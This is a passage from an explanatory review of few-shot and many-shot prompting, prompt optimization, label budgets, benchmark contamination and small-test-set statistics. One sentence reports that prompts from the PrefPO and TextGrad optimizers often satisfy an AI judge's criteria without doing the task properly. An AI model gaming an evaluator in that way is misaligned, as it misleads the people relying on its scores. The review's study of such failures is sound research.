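In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) tested models on sorting sentences from Texas criminal court opinions into six types: fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and other. In their main comparison, few-shot prompts lowered the accuracy of five of the six prompted models. Llama 3 8B fell from 65.4 to 45.8 per cent, and SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text, from 52.1 to 21.6. The sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 5.41 per cent under every prompt. That is exactly the share of test sentences labelled "other" (35 of 647), as would happen if every reply had been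 recorded as "other", so the score doesn't measure Gemini's ability.

The test set is also lopsided. Facts make up 401 of its 647 sentences, so a program that always answers "fact" is right 62 per cent of the time. The examples, however, came in groups of five, one per category, so facts looked no more common than issues. That may have lowered the scores, as balanced examples did in the hate-speech experiments in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. The wording of the prompt mattered even more. Adding five examples lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 14.8 points under one template and 2.2 under another.

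Wang and colleagues tested up to 100 examples with the second template. The scores for 5 to 40 examples were all within 2.3 points of the zero-shot score of 67.2 per cent, a difference that could be noise because a test of 647 sentences has a standard error of almost two points. The score clearly fell only with more examples, to 60.4 per cent with 60 and 53.9 with 100, though Wang and colleagues describe a steady decline. They think their generic legal examples were a poor match for the language of Texas courts. But a hundred examples with the wrong mix of labels could have the same effect, so their advice to avoid few-shot prompts for legal sentences goes further than the evidence.

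### Worked solutions

For mathematics, a demonstration usually includes the solution steps as well as the answer. This is chain-of-thought prompting, and its zero-shot version just tells the model to reason step by step. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on GSM8K's 1,319 school problems and MATH's 5,000 competition problems, using open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

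Cheng and colleagues first found a fault in the usual scoring of GSM8K. Common evaluation programs take the last number in a reply as the answer, but the prompt told models to put the answer in a box. Suppose a question asks how many trees workers planted if a grove grew from 15 trees to 21. A reply that boxes the correct answer, 6, and then mentions the 21 trees would be marked wrong. Examples taught the models to end with the answer, so few-shot prompts looked better than zero-shot ones. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number instead, the zero-shot prompt did best.

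They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" under the old scoring. The more they replaced, the less the examples helped, but the phrase "So the answer is" helped even by itself. When they replaced everything, scores returned to the zero-shot level. This is good evidence that the original gain came from format.

With the scoring fixed, prompts with eight examples, chosen by any of seven methods, mostly did no better than the zero-shot prompt on recent models. The few gains were around 0.2 points on GSM8K, and nearly every few-shot prompt did worse on MATH. Examples with solutions written by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, worked better and occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt. Older or very small models, such as LLaMA2-7B and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA3.2, improved substantially with ordinary examples, which supplied steps they had trouble producing themselves.

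Cheng and colleagues also argue that strong models largely ignore the examples, since replacing half the words in them with "XXX" usually reduced performance only slightly. But their error counts suggest otherwise. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 problems wrong with no examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of those problems were the same. The model always picked its most probable next token, so the examples must have changed its reasoning on many problems, helping about as often as they hurt.

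In a November 2026 test of newer small models, adding examples produced larger gains and larger losses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, gave each model three worked solutions drawn at random from its own correct ones. The table shows average scores over five runs with a zero-shot prompt and with the three examples.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral 3 8B |
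|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| Retrieval (MiddleMatch) | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| Multi-step tasks in apps (AppWorld) | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

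The examples raised seven of the fifteen scores and lowered eight. On MATH500, HotpotQA and MiddleMatch, the model with the lowest zero-shot score gained the most, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results for weaker models. They also reported a precedent for Ministral's 19-point fall on MATH500, finding that examples could lead an earlier Ministral model to copy the simplified reasoning in those examples.

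Models trained to write out long reasoning before answering may benefit from many more worked solutions. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, increasing the number of solutions from 16 to 128 raised Qwen3-14B's score from 66.2 to 73.1 per cent on geometry and from 86.7 to 90.9 on number theory. On DetectiveQA, which asks about detective stories, Qwen3-14B fell from 76.0 to 72.7, while GPT-5.2 rose from 80.5 to 85.7. GPT-5.2's geometry score barely changed. For models without this training, extra solutions gave unstable results and sometimes lowered scores, even for Llama 3.3 70B. These comparisons start at 16 examples, so they don't show whether 16 were better than none.

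To test whether Qwen3-14B used the worked solutions, the researchers gave every geometry question in the examples the solution from the first one, but kept the correct final answers. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, accuracy was 70.6 per cent, against 73.1 with the proper solutions. Adding examples raised accuracy by 3.6 points with the mismatched solutions, about half the 6.9-point gain with the proper ones. Much of the benefit evidently came from something other than the method in each solution.

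### Hundreds and thousands

GPT-3's short context window limited the number of examples in a prompt. Later models accept a hundred thousand tokens or more, which made many-shot prompting possible, where one prompt contains hundreds or thousands of examples. Ou and colleagues credit Agarwal and colleagues (2024) with the first systematic study of many-shot prompting, which reported substantial gains from hundreds of examples. Later work found that tasks with many labels benefited most.

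Ou and colleagues' own results are less regular. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Task | 0 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 16.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 20.3 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 29.8 | 31.8 | 56.0 | 52.2 | out of memory |
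| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 30.9 | 23.6 | out of memory |
| Arithmetic stories (SVAMP) | 13.6 | 10.7 | 14.6 | 45.6 | out of memory |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45.6 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | out of memory |
| Mathematics (MathQA) | 1.2 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 | out of memory |

Accuracy peaked at 256 examples on four of the seven tasks, at 512 on two and at 1,024 on one. CoLA and QNLI are yes/no tasks, where guessing gets about half the answers right, so zero-shot scores of 16.9 and 20.3 per cent suggest that most replies were in the wrong form. Much of the gain from the first eight examples on those two tasks therefore probably came, again, from getting replies into the right form. The later rise on QNLI, from 54.1 to 78.0 per cent, is harder to explain that way. Long prompts hurt accuracy much sooner in openPangu, a smaller model with 1 billion weights, which scored 68.7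 per cent on easy science questions with no examples, 67.9 with eight and 18.2 with 128.

The memory failures happened on a machine with eight processors with 64 gigabytes of memory each. A language model stores a set of numbers for every token of the prompt at every layer, and it compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 50 tokens per demonstration, the film site's 8-shot prompt is 460 tokens long and a 1,024-shot prompt is 51,260. The longer prompt needs about 12,000 times as many comparisons to classify one 50-token review. Reusing stored results for the fixed part of the prompt avoids most of those comparisons on later reviews, but the stored results still take up memory. Worked solutions need even more memory and computation, since one geometry solution in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* can be about 30 times as long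 as a Banking77 example.

Ou and colleagues built AdapShot to choose the number separately for each question. It ranks the stored examples by relevance and adds them in steps. After each step, the program asks the model whether it is confident enough to answer, then computes the entropy of its probabilities for "Yes" and "No":

H = −p(Yes) log p(Yes) − p(No) log p(No)

The program stops adding examples when H, the entropy of the model's reply, is at or below a threshold. In one reading-comprehension question, the threshold was 0.65, roughly the entropy of a 65 to 35 split. Prompts with 4 to 24 examples all gave higher values. With 28 examples, H was 0.623 and the model answered correctly. One weakness is that a confident "No" would also stop the search, because entropy is low whenever the model is sure of its reply.

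AdapShot was more accurate than every fixed number of examples on all seven Qwen2.5-7B tasks. On average it was 5.25 times as fast as 512-shot prompting, partly because it stores and reuses its computation for each example. It also picks more relevant examples, so choosing the right number can't account for all of the gain in accuracy. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, AdapShot scored 51.2 per cent on QNLI, compared with 50.8 for no examples and 57.9 for 512.

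### What another example can add

The simplest thing an example can show is the answer format, and one example is often enough. Llama 3.1 8B learned how to reply from a single news article, and the reply template in Guo and colleagues' prompt achieved much of the same effect without any examples. A strong instruction-tuned model usually follows written format instructions, so examples that only show the format can't improve its score much.

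Examples can also show where one label ends and another begins. A model may know what sarcasm is and still disagree with the people who labelled the tweets about how much exaggeration counts. A few examples can correct this, but only for labels that appear in the prompt. If a pool contains N equally common labels, k random examples will on average cover

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

of them. For AG News, with four labels, eight examples cover 3.6. For Banking77's 77 intents, eight cover 7.6, 77 cover 49 and 256 cover 74. This helps explain why the models in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* kept improving on classification as the prompt grew, while GPT-5.2 gained little from four examples on tasks with between two and six familiar labels.

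Examples are most necessary when the model can't infer what the labels mean without them. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes a test that replaces the names of intents and question types with numbers, so only the demonstrations show which number stands for which class. If 17 means "card arrival", a model has no basis for choosing 17 until the prompt includes an example of that class.

Worked solutions can give a weak model steps it wouldn't produce by itself, but examples are a poor way to supply facts. Llama-3.2-3B got only 23 per cent on TriviaQA with 1,024 examples in the prompt, presumably because the answer to one trivia question rarely helps with another.

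## Labelled data spent on choosing the prompt

Suppose the film site writes twenty versions of a prompt, each with the same five labelled reviews. It tests them on 1,000 other labelled reviews and keeps the version that scores highest. That prompt contains five examples, so the site could report a "5-shot" result. But it used 1,005 labels, and it could have trained a classifier on them instead.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that such results had made language models look much better at learning from a few examples than they were. They asked how well the same models would do without the other 1,000 labels.

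### Three settings called "few-shot"

Perez and colleagues separate three settings according to the labelled data that each one assumes.

- In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the system has a few examples of the new task and many labelled examples of other tasks. The N-way K-shot tests on FewRel belong here.
- In tuned few-shot learning, the model learns from a few examples, but the developers choose the prompt or other settings on a large labelled development set. GPT-3's few-shot scores belong here, as does the film site's.
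- In true few-shot learning, the few examples are the only labelled data, and the developers must use them for every choice.

### Choosing a prompt with five examples

With only five labelled reviews, the site has to use them both as demonstrations and as a test. Cross-validation does this by holding out one review at a time. The other four go into the prompt as demonstrations, and the model predicts the label of the fifth. For a prompt wording p and examples (x₁, y₁) to (x₅, y₅), the score is

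CV(p) = −(1/5) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other four examples, p)

A low score is good because it means the model gave the correct labels high probabilities. The formula uses probabilities instead of accuracy because accuracy on five items can take only six values, so many wordings would tie.

Minimum description length (MDL) adds the examples one by one. The model predicts the first label with no demonstrations, the second with one, and the fifth with four:

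MDL(p) = −(1/5) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, examples 1 to i − 1, p)

The name comes from data compression, since a model that predicts the labels well can store them in fewer bits.

Because the order of the examples also affects the result, Perez and colleagues averaged over every order:

1. Write the five examples in the candidate wording in all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders.
2. Run the model once on each order and record the probability it gives to each correct label, given the text before it.
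3. For description length, average the negative logarithms of all five probabilities over the 120 orders.
4. For cross-validation, use only the fifth probability in each order. Each example comes last in 24 of them.
5. Repeat for every wording and keep the one with the lowest score.

A single review can change which wording is chosen, as this invented case shows. Under wording A, the model gives the five correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 when each review is held out. Under wording B, it gives them 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The cross-validation scores, where lower is better, are 0.48 for A and 0.45 for B, so the site picks B. Without the fifth review, the scores would be 0.30 for A and 0.43 for B, and the site would pick A.

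### The 2021 experiment

Perez and colleagues tested both methods on nine models, from a GPT-2 variant with 82 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They used LAMA, the set of factual prompts covering 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace. Each relation had 12 wordings on average and at most 16.

The two methods chose wordings that scored 5 to 7 points below the best one, closing only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average wording and the best. For models of up to 6.7 billion weights, cross-validation beat the average wording about 56 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. About 27 per cent of the time, it lowered accuracy by around 13 per cent. With the largest GPT-3, it found the best wording 21 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for guessing, but 5 per cent of the time its choice was 40 per cent worse than average. Neither using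 up to 40 examples nor using more computation reliably helped.

Some of the shortfall may be luck. Perez and colleagues apparently chose the best wording by its score on the same 120 test questions they used to report its accuracy. If twelve equally good wordings were each tested on a separate set of 120 questions and got about 30 per cent right, the top one would beat the average by about seven points through chance alone. The real effect should be smaller, because the wordings were presumably tested on the same questions, but the "best" score was still somewhat too high. The comparison with an average wording doesn't have this problem.

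The result was similar for ADAPET, a few-shot method that fine-tunes the model's weights. Its reported average on the SuperGLUE tests was 77.3, with settings chosen on validation data. When Perez and colleagues chose two of its settings by cross-validation on the 32 training examples, it averaged 73.0, slightly worse than the 73.9 for an average setting and behind PET, the older method it was supposed to improve on.

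In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) replied that their own method, PET, does well without a development set if it combines several prompts. On RAFT, a set of real classification tasks with no labelled development or test data available, PET came close to non-expert humans on 7 of 11 tasks. This shows that developers can sometimes avoid choosing a prompt. But PET trains weights on the few examples, so the result doesn't show that anyone can pick a good prompt for a frozen model using five examples.

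### What counts as a label

Perez and colleagues proposed that a tuned few-shot method should compete against supervised learning with the same total number of labels, for training and validation together. The film site's 5-shot prompt should therefore face a fine-tuned encoder that also gets 1,005 labels, some of them for its own development set. They also recommended some rules for counting and reporting:

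- Count every labelled example that influenced any decision, including the choice of prompt, settings, training method and the way of producing the answer.
- Report every prompt considered and how you chose between them.
- Go straight to the test set once the method is fixed, and report how many times you ran it.
- Don't reuse settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark, because those settings carry the benefit of their labels.

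The first rule also applies to zero-shot results. Perez and colleagues point to CLIP, an OpenAI model that sorts images by matching them to written descriptions. Its developers reported high zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, but they had tuned the wording of the descriptions and the label names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million labelled images. Tuning the prompts alone added about 5 per cent. A person who rewrites a prompt after reading the model's answers is also using supervision, even without a formal development set.

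Under the same rule, the label budget includes the labelled pool that a retrieval system draws examples from and the about 250 development items that Li and colleagues needed to find a good order for the examples in the prompt.

### Newer models and plain prompts

The models in the 2021 experiment had no instruction tuning, and much of the benefit of a carefully chosen prompt came from getting them to do the task at all. A plain instruction is more effective with later models. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, on seven benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and medicine.

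| Prompt | Average accuracy | Labels used to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark prompt, no examples | 60.5% | None |
| The same instruction in a structured format | 61.4% | None |
| The same, with a request to reason step by step | 66.2% | None |
| Prompts from two automatic optimizers | 66.3% | 70 to about 9,100 per benchmark |

The optimizers chose up to three demonstrations by testing combinations on labelled data, and one of them also rewrote the instructions. On average, their prompts scored a tenth of a point higher than a plain request to reason, but some differences were larger. On GSM8K, one optimizer raised Qwen3 4B's score from 88.7 to 91.9 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the other lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 68.5 to 56.5 per cent, after choosing its prompt with only 35 training and 35 validation items.

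Aali and colleagues also found that better prompts changed the ranking of models on five of the seven benchmarks. But they compared each model's best score across the prompting methods, which means choosing the prompt on the test set. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts on separate data, with up to 200 training and 300 validation items. The rankings of their five models still changed substantially, though some of the changes may be noise because they didn't repeat the runs. Optimization did little for tasks that the models already did well, and it lowered some scores.

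Evidence is mixed on whether instruction tuning makes models less sensitive to prompt wording. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), almost all instruction-tuned or chat models were less sensitive than their base models, and adding one example reduced sensitivity a lot. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction tuning raised average scores but left most of the sensitivity in place. In one of its examples, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart, though that model dates from 2023. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) attributes some apparent sensitivity to how researchers score answers, as with the faulty AG News parser.

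The 2021 criticism is now somewhat weaker for anyone who writes one sensible prompt and uses it. Such a prompt requires no labelled examples, and on many tasks it now scores about as well as a tuned one. The criticism is stronger than ever for automatic prompt search, which can use hundreds or thousands of labelled examples.

### Prompt search as a form of training

Automatic prompt search, like fine-tuning, learns from errors on labelled examples, but it changes the text of the prompt instead of the weights. It can therefore overfit, learning quirks of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. *TextReg* (2026) describes how an overfitted prompt often gets longer and fills up with narrow instructions that suit particular training examples. Such a prompt may still do well on new items from the same source but fail on harder or slightly different ones.

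GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimizer that learns from written feedback. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compare it directly with training the weights. It works as follows:

1. Split the labelled data into a training set and a validation set. Start a pool of prompts that contains only the original prompt, and score that prompt on every validation item.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, in a way described below.
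3. Run it on three training items, and record the model's output, its score and written feedback on what went wrong.
4. Show all of this to a language model, and ask it to write a better prompt that includes any useful facts or strategies.
5. Run the new prompt on the same three items, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
6. Otherwise, score it on every validation item and add it to the pool.
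7. Repeat until the budget of model runs is gone, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

In the second step, GEPA picks a prompt at random, favouring prompts that have the top score on more validation reviews. Suppose there are four reviews. Prompt A gets the first three right, B the last two, and C only the third. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every review and better on some. A has the top score on three reviews and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B stays in the running despite its lower average because it gets the fourth review right and A doesn't, and a later rewrite may build on that.

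The rewritten prompts can be long. One system answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice, and its original prompt for writing the second search was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version included instructions to look for information the first search had missed, with examples such as searching for the population of the whole Madeira archipelago if the first search had found only that of a small parish. Fine-tuning would have stored this guidance in the model's weights instead of the prompt.

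### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO has the model make a group of attempts at each training item (12 in this study) and adjusts the weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely. They used it to train a LoRA adapter on Qwen3 8B, with 24,000 attempts per task. Every method had the same labelled data.

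| Task | Labels (training + validation) | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 150 + 300 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 150 + 300 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 150 + 300 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Hiding private details (PUPA) | 111 + 111 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | about 123 + 123 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
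| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 45 + 45 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and lost on AIME. Its lead on LiveBench-Math was less than one question on a test set of about 123. The large leads were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's feedback listed the documents the system had failed to find. GRPO received only a score, so GEPA got more information from the same labels. GRPO also gained just one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts, which suggests it barely learned the task. When Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a version of HoVer, GEPA led by a similar margin.

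Over its whole search, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 model runs per task, about 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO. The reported figure of up to 35 times fewer counts only the runs before GEPA found its final prompt on IFBench, when a developer wouldn't yet know that the search could stop. Neither figure measures label use, since both methods had the same labels. The comparison also doesn't show how GEPA would do against ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the test Perez and colleagues proposed.

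GEPA works on models whose weights the developer can't change. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2, and even prompts it had written for Qwen3 8B raised that average to 62.0. But *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that an optimized prompt often loses its advantage on another benchmark or another model.

### Searching with few labels

A prompt search needs enough validation items to tell a better prompt from a lucky one. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five benchmarks, mostly with 14 to 32 validation items. In the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items but 5.2 on the test items. On a task about hearsay in US law, GPT-4o-mini answered three more of the 25 validation items correctly, a gain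 of 12 points, but one fewer of the 49 test items. In a separate check, they deliberately gave the search access to the test examples, and accuracy was 95.3 per cent, compared with 73.4 per cent without them.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking claims both scored 16 out of 24 on the development set, but one got ten more answers right than the other on 120 new items. A search that relied on those 24 items could not have told which prompt was better.

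GEPA has some protection against choosing a worse prompt because it keeps the original in the pool and can return it if nothing else does better on validation. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs returned the original five-word prompt when the budget was 250 model calls. With 1,000 calls, only 5 per cent of runs did. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts scored 34.0 per cent on hard arithmetic problems, while the original prompt scored 62.4 per cent. This is weak evidence against GEPA, since Singh wrote a new version of the program and tested it on 50 problems. Singh also used 30 training problems and no separate validation set, so the search ran without the check that would have favoured the original prompt.

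One way to save labels is to have a language model judge the outputs. PrefPO (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) has a model choose which of two outputs better meets written criteria, and uses its choices to guide how the prompt is rewritten. A prompt can then meet the criteria without doing the task properly. Singhal et al. found this in 37 per cent of PrefPO's prompts and 86 per cent of those from TextGrad, another optimizer.

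Most prompt searches still use labelled data, in widely varying amounts. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026), which covers reviews of research evidence, clearly states how many labels it uses and tests the result on 1,076 further items. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) lists the labels used by several optimizers, including PRIME.

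| Prompt search | Training labels | Validation labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, Mitra and Mahmud | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Reviews of research evidence | 59 | 59 | 118 |
| HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| PRIME, on online comments | 972 | 900 | 1,872 |
| GSM8K, Aali and colleagues | 6,725 | 100 | 6,825 |

By Perez and colleagues' rule, a supervised model in the same comparison should get the number of labels in the last column.

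## Test data seen in training, small test sets and weak baselines

A comparison between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one can be unfair even when both use the same number of labels. The prompted model's training data may include the benchmark's test examples. The test set may be too small to tell the two models apart, or the researchers may have chosen a weak supervised baseline.

### The emotion corpus

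Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, labels or training split in a model's training data. The model may recall the answers to particular test items, or it may have seen only the training split and learned how that dataset's labels work. Either can be mistaken for general skill at the task, which most readers take a score to measure.

In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) gave eight typed decision models 498 social media posts and asked which of six emotions each post expressed. Two open models of about 1.9 billion weights, decider-2b and this-that-model-1.0, got 80.3 and 80.5 per cent right. None of the others passed 53 per cent, and Jev got 50.4. This-that-model-1.0 is adapted from decider-2b, whose published training data include the training split of the same emotion corpus, so the two models'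 lead may come from training on that corpus.

Rafe and Das first removed the test posts whose text also appears in that training split. Accuracy on the other 468 was still 80.3 per cent, so recall of identical posts can't explain the lead. This check might have missed reworded copies, but they would have to be very common to account for 30 points.

They then asked the same question about 492 Reddit comments from another dataset, GoEmotions, which isn't in either model's listed training data. The two models scored 61.8 and 61.2 per cent and Jev 60.4, a difference well within chance. If the models were better at recognising emotion in general, they should have kept a lead here too. The remaining explanation is that they were familiar with the first corpus's kind of post and way of assigning labels. Those labels came from hashtags, whereas human raters labelled the Reddit comments. A post such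 as "Three weeks until the results come out" could belong under fear or joy, and the training split shows which is usual. Because the two datasets differ in both text and labelling, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

An encoder openly fine-tuned on the emotion corpus reached 93.8 per cent by learning the same conventions. Comparing this with decider-2b's "zero-shot" 80.3 per cent would not test zero-shot learning against fine-tuning, because decider-2b had also trained on the corpus.

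Training on a benchmark doesn't always put a model ahead on it, though. The developer of Kev-9B, another open decision model, lists Banking77 among its training sets, yet the model's 84.9 per cent on Banking77 was not significantly above Jev's 82.1. The model decider-2b was trained on CLINC-150, a set of requests with 150 intents, but trailed Jev on it by about five points. A list of training data can identify scores that may be inflated, but it isn't enough to estimate by how much.

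### Probing a model with secret training data

TypeSafe AI hasn't released Jev's training data, so outsiders can only look for indirect signs that it included test questions. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, found such a sign in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in English. Jev answers without showing any working, and its vendor lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Yet it got 94.3 per cent of the 2,207 calculation-heavy questions right, compared with 91.3 per cent on the other subjects. The open model Qwen3.8-27B did worse on the calculation questions, scoring 74.7 per cent on them and 83.0 on the rest. Jev also did worse on the calculation questions in C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese.

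Deußer and colleagues tried two changes to the MMLU questions:

- They moved every option to a different letter. Jev still scored 94.3 per cent, so it had not just memorised that the answer to a question was "C".
- They removed the question and left only the subject and the four options. Accuracy fell to 31.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent from guessing, so Jev was not recognising the right answer from the options alone.

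Neither change can detect memorised question-answer pairs. Changing the numbers in the questions would detect them, because the memorised answers would then be wrong, but Deußer and colleagues left that test for later. They think exposure to MMLU is the most plausible explanation but say they can't confirm it.

### Data that a model can't have seen

Researchers can avoid testing on data the model saw in training by using text written after its training ended. PolicyBench, the set of artificial support tickets described earlier, dates from October 2026, so it is newer than Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024. The model still got 90.9 per cent right when it saw neutral letters and the written rules, so it must have applied rules it was reading for the first time. But artificial tickets may be tidier than real ones, and the tests did not include a classifier trained on the task.

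Testing on private data also reduces the risk that models saw the test examples in training. In November 2026, *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models on data from Dialpad, a company that runs phone systems for contact centres. The models received no demonstrations or further training. The six classification tasks included choosing the outcome of a call from 30 labels and checking whether an agent had followed a required step. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest average accuracy, 78.6 per cent, and Jev averaged 75.5 per cent.

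The order was reversed on public data, where Jev had beaten the same Qwen model on 27 of Deußer and colleagues' 37 datasets. The detailed results suggest a cause other than contamination of Jev, although contamination could also explain the reversal. On the four tasks about whole calls, the two models were level, at 76.8 and 76.5 per cent. Qwen's lead came from the two tasks in which the right answer could be "none of these". Jev chose the correct intent for 92.1 per cent of the requests that had one, but it recognised only 21.5 per cent of those that had none, against 81.3 per cent for Qwen.

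The contact-centre results show that zero-shot models can do useful work on data that were never public. They don't show that these models match fine-tuning, because Laskar and colleagues didn't train a classifier for comparison. The researchers also note that nobody documented how whole calls were labelled, and that the customer requests in the intent task are synthetic.

### How much a small test set can show

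A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Under the usual normal approximation, a score of 90 per cent on 200 test items has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 85.8 to 94.2 per cent. On 2,000 items the interval is 88.7 to 91.3, so ten times the items narrows it only about threefold. The approximation is unreliable for small test sets and for scores near 100 per cent. A perfect score on 50 items gives an interval of zero width, although a model with a true accuracy of 97 per cent would get all 50 right about one time in five.

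By this formula, a score of about 80 per cent on the contact-centre task, which has 173 calls, is uncertain by six points either way. The averages over all six tasks are uncertain by at least a point and a half. The models ranked third to eleventh are within 2.3 points of each other, so their order means little.

Comparing two models on the same items calls for a paired test, which looks only at the items where exactly one of them is right. Suppose the film site tries a prompted model and a fine-tuned encoder on the same 200 reviews. The prompted model gets 180 right and the encoder 188. These scores are compatible with very different patterns of errors:

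| | Only the encoder is right | Only the prompted model is right | Chance of so uneven a split if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors mostly shared | 10 | 2 | 4% |
| Errors mostly separate | 18 | 10 | 18% |

The encoder is probably better in the first row, but the gap in the second could well be due to chance. This comparison is called McNemar's test. Readers can't run it from the two accuracies alone, so researchers need to publish either its result or each model's individual answers.

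The opposite mistake is more common in claims that prompting "matches" fine-tuning. A difference that isn't significant may still be large. On 2,000 workflow decisions, Rafe and Das found Kev-9B 1.9 points behind Jev, with an interval from 4.0 points behind to 0.1 ahead, which is consistent with both a tie and a four-point gap. They built the interval by resampling whole cases, because the decisions came from 400 cases, five per case, and could not be assumed independent.

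To support a claim that two models match, researchers should say beforehand how large a gap in accuracy would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that gap. Suppose a gap of one point matters, the models are equally accurate, and on a tenth of the items one model is right and the other is wrong. It then takes about 3,800 items to narrow the 95% interval to one point either way, and few test sets in this literature are that large.

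All these intervals describe one fixed prompt. A claim about few-shot prompting in general also has to allow for the choice of examples in the prompt. In the 2025 experiments that compared example order with selection, accuracy typically had a standard deviation of 2.25 points across random sets of examples. At 90 per cent accuracy on 2,000 items, adding that variation to the sampling error widens the interval from ±1.3 points to about ±4.6. Averaging accuracy over five random draws of examples narrows it to about ±2.4. Testing on more items would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the examples.

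### Formatting that should make no difference

Prompt layout adds still more variation. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates layouts of a prompt with the same content but different capitalization, spacing, option numbering and separators between fields. For example, "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE -". They tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks, with models including LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76.

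The choice of prompt layout also sometimes changed which model won. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14 per cent chance that the other led by at least two points under a different layout. In 76 per cent of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items. A significance test accounts for chance differences in which items were sampled, but not for the arbitrary choice of layout.

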